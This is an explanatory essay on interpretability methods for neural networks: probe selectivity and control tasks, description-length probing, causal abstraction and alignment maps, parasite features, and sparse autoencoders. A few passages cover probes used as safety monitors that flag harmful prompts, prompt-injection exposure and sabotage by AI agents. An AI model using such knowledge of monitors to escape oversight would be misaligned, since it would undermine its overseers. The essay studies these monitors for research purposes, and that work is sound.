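Probes can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used a language model called ELMo and about 40,000 training sentences in which every word had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "dog" was assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag in every sentence. These random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

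A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with low selectivity can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
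| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the MLP probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer and penalising large weights both helped. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to restrain probes.

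Judging probes by selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps with both the real task and the control task. If so, control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for this reason. It found that a probing method that seemed unlikely to learn the task itself still reached 74.5% on random tags.

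The XOR probe would pass this test. It has two hidden neurons, far too few to memorise a vocabulary, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks detect a probe that can memorise, but not a small probe that performs a simple calculation the network never made.

### Presence and use

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for simple probes. They argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations R contain about a label T. The standard measure is the mutual information,

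I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe provides an upper limit. If the probe gives the correct label a probability q, it pays a penalty of −log₂ q bits, and its average penalty on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error.

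Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 bits, which shows that the activation contains at least 0.49 bits about the tag. A better probe that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.07 bits, which raises the minimum to 0.93 bits. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. In the XOR example, the MLP probe correctly shows that the activation contains everything needed to tell whether a and b differ.

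Pimentel and colleagues also point out that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations identify the sentence, and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct. The researchers therefore estimate how much more information about grammar a language model provides than word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher for the language model BERT than for the word vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

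They ask whether information is present, while Hewitt and Liang ask whether the network has organised it so that a simple function can read it, which would make it more plausible that later layers use it. Strong probes suit the first question and restricted probes the second, but neither shows that the network uses the information. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task.

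Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. In *amnesic probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the directions that linear probes relied on and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their finding that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the model's task.

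*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to find a direction associated with giving in and changing an answer in each of three language models. Removing the direction had no effect in the models where the probe scored 0.632 and 0.710, although even the 0.632 score was significantly better than chance. In the model where the probe scored 0.778, removal reduced the share of answers that changed by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the result shows that statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a model uses the direction a probe finds.

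Ablation is also harder to interpret with a nonlinear probe. The XOR probe has no direction of its own to remove, and deleting a or b would also disrupt whatever the network does with French texts or questions. (Alignment maps, which build interventions into the fitting, face the same choice about how flexible the fitted function should be.)

### Charging the probe for its complexity

Later in 2020, Pimentel and several of the same colleagues proposed a compromise between accuracy and simplicity in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra et al., 2020). They agree that choosing probes only for accuracy reveals nothing about the activations, but argue that choosing them only for simplicity is no better. Looking up each word's usual tag in a table already gives 86% accuracy on English parts of speech, so very simple probes do best on vectors that merely identify the word.

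They recommend training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. In one experiment, they trained 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers for each combination of language, task and type of word vector. They measured each probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels, then kept only the probes for which no other probe was both simpler and more accurate. The curve through these probes shows how much accuracy increases with complexity.

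Simple probes identified parts of speech about as well as complex ones, and BERT had little or no advantage over context-free vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. When they probed for the full grammatical structure of English sentences, BERT's curve covered an area of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the best context-free vectors. The curves depend on the measure of complexity, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed measure.

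Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and complexity in one number, the bits needed to send the labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send a label to which the probe assigns probability p. Bob has no trained probe at first, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block while Bob uses it to decode.

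For example, suppose Alice has 16 labels, each either noun or verb. The first four take 1 bit each to encode, since there is no probe yet. If the activations represent the distinction clearly, a probe trained on these four might give the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next four, which then take 1.3 bits together. After eight labels, it might give 0.95, so the last eight take 0.6 bits together, bringing the total to 5.9. With random labels, the probabilities might be 0.5 for the second block and 0.6 for the last, when a few words have begun to recur. The blocks would then take 4, 4 and 5.9 bits, or 13.9 in total. With enough data, a large probe might eventually become equally accurate on both sets of labels, but the random labels would still take more bits in total because they were harder to learn.

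In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and training minimises the total number of bits, which penalises large probes directly. Voita and Titov applied both versions to Hewitt and Liang's control task. In ELMo's lowest layer, which contains no context, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But with the weights included, it took 267,000 bits to send the random tags and only 163,000 to send the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

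Training also removed neurons that helped too little to justify keeping them. On ELMo's next layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Description length measures how easily a probe can learn a property from the activations. Like selectivity, it can't show whether the network or the probe computed the property. The XOR of two clearly stored bits is easy to learn, and a probe with two hidden neurons takes little data to transmit, so the description length would be short even if the network had never compared the bits.

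### Linear and nonlinear probes on current models

ELMo and BERT are several generations old, but researchers still use these controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, adapts control tasks to activations from a model's written reasoning. Many of today's probes are monitors that warn of false answers or harmful requests. Lee and Kondor built one to flag a model that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is an XOR-type problem, and letting the probe multiply raised the AUC from 0.906 to 0.976. Because a monitor only has to be accurate, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe compares the request with the response.

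When the test data resemble the training data, nonlinear probes often add little over linear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUCs never differed by more than 0.01. Which probe does better can depend on the amount of training data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), the MLP probe was worse than the linear one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a dataset of 565 examples, but slightly better in all 12 on a dataset of 15,384.

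A monitor also has to work on unfamiliar data, and results conflict on whether complex probes do better there. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes for hidden malicious instructions on strictly held-out data. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.964, while the most complex type averaged 0.897, although all types shared one training configuration that may not have suited the complex ones. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), an MLP gained only 0.037 on average when medical questions changed style. For the hardest style, a *difference-of-means* probe beat the standard linear probe by 0.070. This probe uses the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), difference-of-means probes also transferred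 best from one language model to another.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found more benefit from an MLP. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions and tested them on two other sets of questions. The table gives the AUC of the MLP and of the best of three linear probes.

| Model | Test set | Best linear probe | MLP |
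| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.703 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.558 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.633 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.661 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.671 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.672 | 0.573 |

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the model's information about correctness, but their labels allow another explanation. To stop probes from relying on clues such as answer length, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to predict whether that verdict was right. This is another XOR-type problem, because the verdict is right when it matches the answer's actual correctness. Most of the linear probes beat chance, so the models had apparently done some of the comparison. The MLP may have done the rest itself, so correctness could still lie along a single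 direction.

One way to test such an explanation is to give the same probe the raw input. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) did this with CLIP, an image-and-text model. In an early layer, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on spatial relations, higher than a linear probe. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, so its score on that layer is no evidence that CLIP had computed the relation.

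### Adding complexity one order at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, developed a probe whose complexity people can adjust after training. It is a polynomial in the activation z, averaged over all the words of a prompt:

s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each later term raises a weighted sum of the neurons, uₖᵣ·z, to the power k, where k runs from 2 to 5. There are 64 terms for each power. For the XOR example, one second-order term is enough, since (a − b)² is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

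Training first fits the linear probe and freezes its weights. It then fits the second-order terms to improve the prediction, freezes those, and continues to the third order. A monitor can therefore stop after any order. If the linear part already assigns a high probability that a prompt is harmless, the monitor can skip the higher-order terms.

Oldfield and colleagues trained these probes to recognise harmful prompts in a dataset called WildGuardMix. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching harmful prompts and penalises false alarms. On test prompts from the same dataset, the full polynomial beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points across four language models. The gains were larger on two other datasets, tested with one layer of Gemma 3 27B, where F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7 on ToxicChat and from 66.3 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation data. On ToxicChat, the polynomial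 caught more of the toxic prompts (82.2% against 78.7%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the others (8.0% against 12.5%), so a stricter or looser threshold alone doesn't explain the improvement. An MLP of about the same size also beat the linear probe on ToxicChat, with an F1 of 53.0.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, likewise found that more training data and more flexible probes improved detection of sabotage by AI agents in settings unlike the training data. They had 163,016 training examples, compared with about 69,000 for Oldfield and colleagues and at least 643,000 for the trivia probes. Large training sets may allow flexible probes to generalise, but none of these projects shows how much of the gain comes from information that the target model stores nonlinearly.

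The polynomial is easier to decompose than an MLP because its second-order part gives an exact contribution for every pair of neurons on any prompt. When Oldfield and colleagues tested a prompt asking for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the polynomial up to second order gave a score of 18.11, of which the pair of neurons 4830 and 2483 contributed 0.005. But that layer has 5,376 neurons, which form about 14.4 million pairs. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations mean little to people, and suggest using fewer of them or replacing the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder.

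## Matching networks to algorithms: why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Probes can find information that a network never uses, so researchers need a separate experiment to test for use. *Causal abstraction* includes that experiment. A researcher proposes an algorithm the network might be running, changes one step of the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. If they agree for every such change, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

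To make the matching change, the researcher has to know where the network stores the algorithm's variables. An alignment map specifies this, but a flexible map causes the same problem as a flexible probe.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Sutter and colleagues study a task called hierarchical equality, which comes from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues. The input has four items, each a list of four numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" if

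(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The task's answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm stores whether the left pair matches as L and whether the right pair matches as R, then compares L with R. Another copies x₁ unchanged and makes all the comparisons at the end. Both are always correct, so we can't tell from a network's ordinary answers which one it runs.

An *interchange intervention* provides more evidence. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B), so L, R and the answer are all "yes", and the source is (C, D, E, E), for which L is "no". The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives L its value from the source. The algorithm now compares "no" with "yes" and answers "no". If the network also stores L, copying the part of its activation that holds L from the source run into the base run should change its answer to "no"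 as well.

A network can spread a variable over many neurons, so the right part may not be a group of neurons. The alignment map therefore turns the activation into a list of the same length, in which certain numbers stand for L. The researcher swaps those numbers, then applies the map's inverse to turn the list back into an activation.

*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues developed, finds the map by training:

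1. Choose a layer of the network, and decide how many numbers in the new list will stand for each variable.
2. Pick a base, a source and a variable to swap. Run the algorithm with the swap and record its answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply the map to both activations.
4. Overwrite the base's numbers for that variable with the source's numbers.
5. Apply the inverse of the map and let the remaining layers run as usual.
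6. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, and adjust the map to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

After many repetitions, researchers test the map on new pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. For a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing gives about 50%.

Training scores only the final answers, so it doesn't directly test whether the numbers that stand for L are related to comparing x₁ and x₂.

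Geiger and colleagues restricted the map to an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch or bend them. Such a map suits a network that stores each variable along its own directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be orthogonal.

### The theorem

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, that some unrestricted map will match any network to any algorithm for a task, rests on five assumptions:

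1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs leave different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
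5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which is plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual type of language model) with random weights satisfies it with probability 1. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third assumption can fail because some language models have a last layer that can't make every word the most likely one, but earlier work found that this seldom matters in practice.

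The proof builds the map using the fact that every input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. In a simplified version with two numbers per list, the map turns the activation for input 17 into (17, 17) and the activation for input 42 into (42, 42). The first number stands for the algorithm's variable, so with input 17 as the base and input 42 as the source, the swap produces (42, 17).

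No ordinary input produces this list, because its two numbers disagree, so the map's builder can still choose which activation the list maps back to. The list also identifies both inputs, so the builder can work out what the algorithm would output with its variable from input 42 and everything else from input 17. Suppose the output is "no". By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output "no", and so do infinitely many others close to it. The builder assigns one of the unused ones to (42, 17). The same procedure works for every other combination, because there are uncountably many activations to choose from and only countably many combinations.

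This map passes every test, but it is a giant lookup table, and filling it in requires running the algorithm. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. As with the probe that computed XOR itself, the tool performs the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

### Success on networks that can't do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but training might never find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds. The first was the identity map, which leaves the activation unchanged, and with it they searched for the best neurons to swap. The second was the usual orthogonal matrix. The third was a reversible neural network, designed so that its inverse is easy to compute.

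A network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on hierarchical equality, was more than 99% accurate. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm that uses L and R matched the early layers much better than the third. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the network works out L and R early on and no longer keeps them separate by the third layer. But with reversible networks as maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the evidence for this conclusion. The most complex maps even reached a match of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

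The algorithm that copies x₁ stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues looked at how well the reversible network fitted its own training data. With 1,000 training examples it reached over 99%, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%. They conclude that it was probably too small to hold the complicated function that the proof calls for. (This task also falls outside the theorem, strictly speaking, because its inputs are real numbers and therefore uncountable.)

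They then turned to language models and the task in which Juana and Kristi find a mango. Their algorithm has one variable, for whether the names come in the order "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to" or "Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to". They tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger ones learn the task. Yet reversible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models before training, when their weights were random. The maps also matched it to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which still can't do the task, though less accurately than before training.

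A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and combines them with "or". Another checks whether x₃ = x₄, checks whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and combines the results with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of the first algorithm in chosen neurons of its second layer. At that layer, linear maps matched the correct algorithm perfectly and the wrong one only about 75% of the time. For a network trained on the second algorithm, linear maps matched the wrong one about 65% of the time. With reversible maps, this difference between the right and wrong algorithms almost disappeared for one network and disappeared for the other.

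This is the clearest evidence that a flexible map can obscure the distinction it is meant to reveal. It is weaker evidence in favour of linear maps, because the researchers had put the variables into particular neurons, where a linear map can always recover them. A network that stores its variables nonlinearly would be a harder test for a linear map.

Sutter and colleagues use the term *non-linear representation dilemma* for the choice between a map that may miss something and one that matches everything. Nobody has a principled way to make this choice, so they recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps for features that people have reason to believe are linear.

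### What training changes

Training affects how complex the map has to be to score well. The 410M model starts to learn the names task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

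Sutter and colleagues suspect that the model learns to store the variable linearly, but write that they can't justify it formally. One reason for caution is that orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may have been learning some of the task themselves.

The theorem also doesn't cover how a map will perform on inputs it wasn't built for. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, reversible maps still scored perfectly and orthogonal maps did fairly well. The earlier success on the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names.

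### The argument over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already questioned whether linear maps are safe. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can create *interpretability illusions*, in which a swap changes the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the method. (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop it, is an author on both sides.)

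Makelov and colleagues' main example is a network that copies its input x to its output, using three hidden neurons:

H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x, output = 0·H₁ + 2·H₂ + 1·H₃

The value travels through H₃. H₁ also contains x, but the output ignores it. H₂ would affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden neurons are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping H₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Now suppose a researcher instead swaps along the direction that points equally towards H₁ and H₂. The two activations differ by 4 in H₁, and the swap spreads this difference over both neurons, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The intervention succeeds without changing H₃ because it moves information from H₁, which has no effect on the output, to H₂, which does but is normally inactive.

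Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by splitting a direction into two parts. Moving along one part doesn't change the next layer, because the effects on its weighted sums cancel out. They then swap along only the other part. If this swap has a much smaller effect than the original, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu and colleagues apply this test to H₃, which everyone agrees is the correct answer. Lowering H₂ by 1 while raising H₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the H₃ direction is also invisible to the output. Without that part, the swap gives only 1.8 instead of 5, and the test condemns the correct direction. The same calculation for the mixed direction gives 2.6:

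| Direction | Output after a full swap | Output after removing the invisible part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H₃ alone | 5 | 1.8 |
| H₁ and H₂ equally | 5 | 2.6 |

The real route therefore does worse on the test than the false one. Wu and colleagues add that the original code also stretches the remaining part back to full length, which they expect to make the problem worse. In this network, though, the stretching would raise both outputs to 5, so the test would accept both directions and still fail to tell them apart.

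Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. Makelov and colleagues had looked for a direction in GPT-2 that represents the position of a name, in the same kind of task as the Juana and Kristi example. In the layers where they reported illusions, the interchange intervention accuracy was between 0.0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and note that their own experiments with another language model reached around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, based on the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names.

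The reply is convincing about the test but doesn't remove the original worry. Wu and colleagues consider the mixed direction a fact about the network, which one can view as containing two ways to copy its input. That is reasonable if the aim is to find ways to control the output. But H₂ is zero on every ordinary input, so the mixed direction would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its answer.

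### Parasite features

In the copying network, the false route at least carried the right information. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also connect two unrelated things. No competent model of English follows the grammar rule they invented, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

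A model may well have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The first is called a *discriminative direction* and the second a *steering direction*. A map that reads from a discriminative direction and writes to an unrelated steering direction creates a *parasite feature*.

Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let g stand for gender, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n control the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so the man is at (−1, −3) and the woman at (1, −3). When an invertible linear map swaps a single number, the new activation is always

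h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads from and w the direction that it writes to. The two directions can differ, as long as r · w = 1.

Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3). With the man as the base and the woman as the source, g differs by 2, so the swap adds 2 × (1, 3) = (2, 6). The result is (1, 3), and the model continues with "are". If the source is another man, the difference is zero and nothing changes. With the woman as the base and the man as the source, the result is (−1, −9), and the model continues with "is". All of these outputs agree with the invented rule.

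In real models, activations vary within each group, so the map must amplify differences in g by the right amount. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if some amplification k satisfies

(M + δ) / 2D < k < G / S

The left-hand limit ensures that a swap between groups always changes the output. The groups lie beyond −D and D on the discriminative direction, M is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero on the steering direction, and δ is the threshold for changing the output. The right-hand limit ensures that a swap within a group never changes the output. G is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and the threshold, and S is the largest spread within a group.

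An orthogonal map must read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify anything. In the example, it can move n by at most half the difference in g, from −3 to −2, so the verb stays singular. If the genders were at −10 and 10, it could move n to 7, and the verb would become plural. Orthogonal maps therefore need stricter conditions to find parasite features, but Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps can find them.

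### Parasites in real models

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than orthogonal ones. These maps rotate the whole activation, then apply a further linear function, such as a stretch, to just two of its numbers. Training such a map on 400 sentence pairs was enough to make gender control the verb in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

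Sutter and colleagues measured success by how much a swap raises the odds of the verb form that the invented rule requires. In Qwen2-1.5B, another language model, the best layer raised the odds about 17-fold with the extra linear step and about 8-fold without it. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map raised them about 12-fold. Rotations may also have found a spurious match there, though the researchers leave this open.

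The second case matters more because nobody would seriously propose the gender rule as an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A published benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that such a model might use a carry variable, as people do on paper. If the model does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which needs one, should change the second answer from 91 to 81. Orthogonal maps had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

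The success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses a carry in this way, because Sutter and colleagues could also train maps that made the same carry information change the answer by other amounts. They tried every number from 1 to 9, and the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time in each case, even though a carry in ordinary arithmetic never changes a sum by 7, for example.

Removing the two dimensions found by the map lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions gave about the same accuracy. The model hardly needs the dimensions the map found to add, although other parts of it could have compensated for the loss.

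The most informative check was to move activations to every point of a plane and plot the resulting outputs, which was possible because the extra linear step involves only two numbers. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the invented rule and the carry, the two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. These inputs started in a neutral region between the outputs, so the difference between the groups did not normally decide the answer.

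Testing on new words exposed the maps for untrained models, but it offers less protection here. In a third experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. When they tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics still made the intended sentiment 37 times more likely relative to the other one. A parasite feature can generalise because both of its directions are real, and only the connection between them comes from the map.

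Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described as a special case of parasite features. Their own argument holds whether or not the next layer ignores a direction, so it avoids the main objection in the reply. But it requires knowing that two directions are unrelated, which they admit is hard to define inside a neural network. For gender and verbs, English grammar is enough to establish this. For the carry, the evidence is the other amounts, the ablation and the picture. Llama may still use a carry variable stored nonlinearly, but finding it would take a more flexible map, which could also match algorithms that the model doesn't run.

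## Sparse autoencoders with deeper encoders and nonlinear decoders

Probes and alignment maps start from a label or an algorithm that a researcher supplies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of features, so it can find ones that nobody thought to look for. But without a label or algorithm to check the features against, it is harder to tell whether a more flexible SAE has found something in the target model or computed it by itself.

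### The standard equations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = S(ReLU(Ex + b))

x̂ = c + Dz

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and S is a rule that limits how many features are active. In a *TopK* SAE, S keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Other designs leave out S and penalise active features during training.

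The encoder is nonlinear because ReLU and S set most strengths to exactly zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps, using two features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with some small probability and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both are active and cancel out. If the probability is 5%, these two functions explain about 95% of each feature's variation. The best linear function of h explains only 50%, however rare the features are. *Superposition* means storing more features than there are numbers to hold them, and the main purpose of SAEs is to undo it.

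The choice of threshold also restricts what an SAE can find. According to *Projecting Assumptions*, a ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active depends on the values of the other features, which allows more complicated boundaries. But TopK activates the same number of features on every input, even though some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

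The decoder has no thresholds. It computes x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is column i of D. Raising zᵢ by 1 adds dᵢ to the result, whatever other features are active, so people can treat each feature as one fixed direction. They can check which output words the direction makes more likely, or add it to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. In GAM terms, the decoder is an additive model whose shape functions are all straight lines, except that each contribution is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

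### What a one-layer encoder misses

An SAE's encoder applies the same short formula to every activation. An older method called *sparse coding* instead searches separately for a few features that rebuild each activation well. This is slower but can find better combinations. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the formula's shortfall relative to the search the *amortisation gap*. They prove that the gap can't be zero when each activation is a sum of up to K of N features, with K at least 2, and has fewer than N numbers but enough for a search to succeed.

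Three features in two dimensions are enough to illustrate the problem. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and suppose that at most two are active at once, with positive strengths. Each activation then has only one possible explanation:

| Activation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| (−3, −1) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

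For feature 1, a one-layer encoder computes ReLU(e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + b). When feature 1 is active alone, the activation is (1, 0) at strength 1 and (2, 0) at strength 2, so e₁ must be 1 and b must be 0. Adding feature 2 raises x₂ but should not change the encoder's output for feature 1, so e₂ must be 0. But then the encoder returns 1 for the activation (1, −2), where the correct output is 3. A two-layer encoder can compute ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(−x₂)), which is correct in all three cases.

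O'Neill and Klindt compared the standard encoder with an MLP encoder on artificial data, with 16 features stored in 8 numbers and 3 features active at a time. When they trained both on the true feature strengths, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was about 0.1 higher for the largest MLP than for the standard encoder. When the methods also had to learn the features from scratch, the MLP recovered the strengths only slightly better than the standard encoder, while sparse coding did more than 10% better than either.

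They then trained SAEs with each encoder on GPT-2 small, using 16,896 features. With about 40 features active in both, the MLP reduced the reconstruction error from 0.062 to 0.051, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. To check whether the features were still understandable, they had GPT-4 describe 200 features from each SAE. A second copy of GPT-4 then used each description to predict which of ten new texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both SAEs.

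A common objection is that a stronger encoder may find features that the target model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues attribute one version of this argument to the developers of an SAE variant, who didn't test it. The target model's next layer also reads activations through weighted sums and simple thresholds, so it may be unable to use anything that takes a long search to find. O'Neill and Klindt think this is too cautious, because activations result from many rounds of computation. That explains how a network could produce such a feature, but not how it would use it. In the three-feature example, a single ReLU neuron in the next layer couldn't read feature 1 exactly either, though two layers together could.

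### Deep SAEs and the limits of description scores

A *deep SAE* adds ordinary layers to both the encoder and the decoder, with the sparse layer in the middle. Tests in 2025 on GPT-2 small used 24,576 features with 128 active at once, and one or two extra layers on each side. Language models described the features, then used the descriptions to predict whether a feature would be active in a text and on which words. By these measures, the deep SAEs' features were at least as easy to describe as a standard SAE's, and slightly easier when predicting whether a feature would be active in a text.

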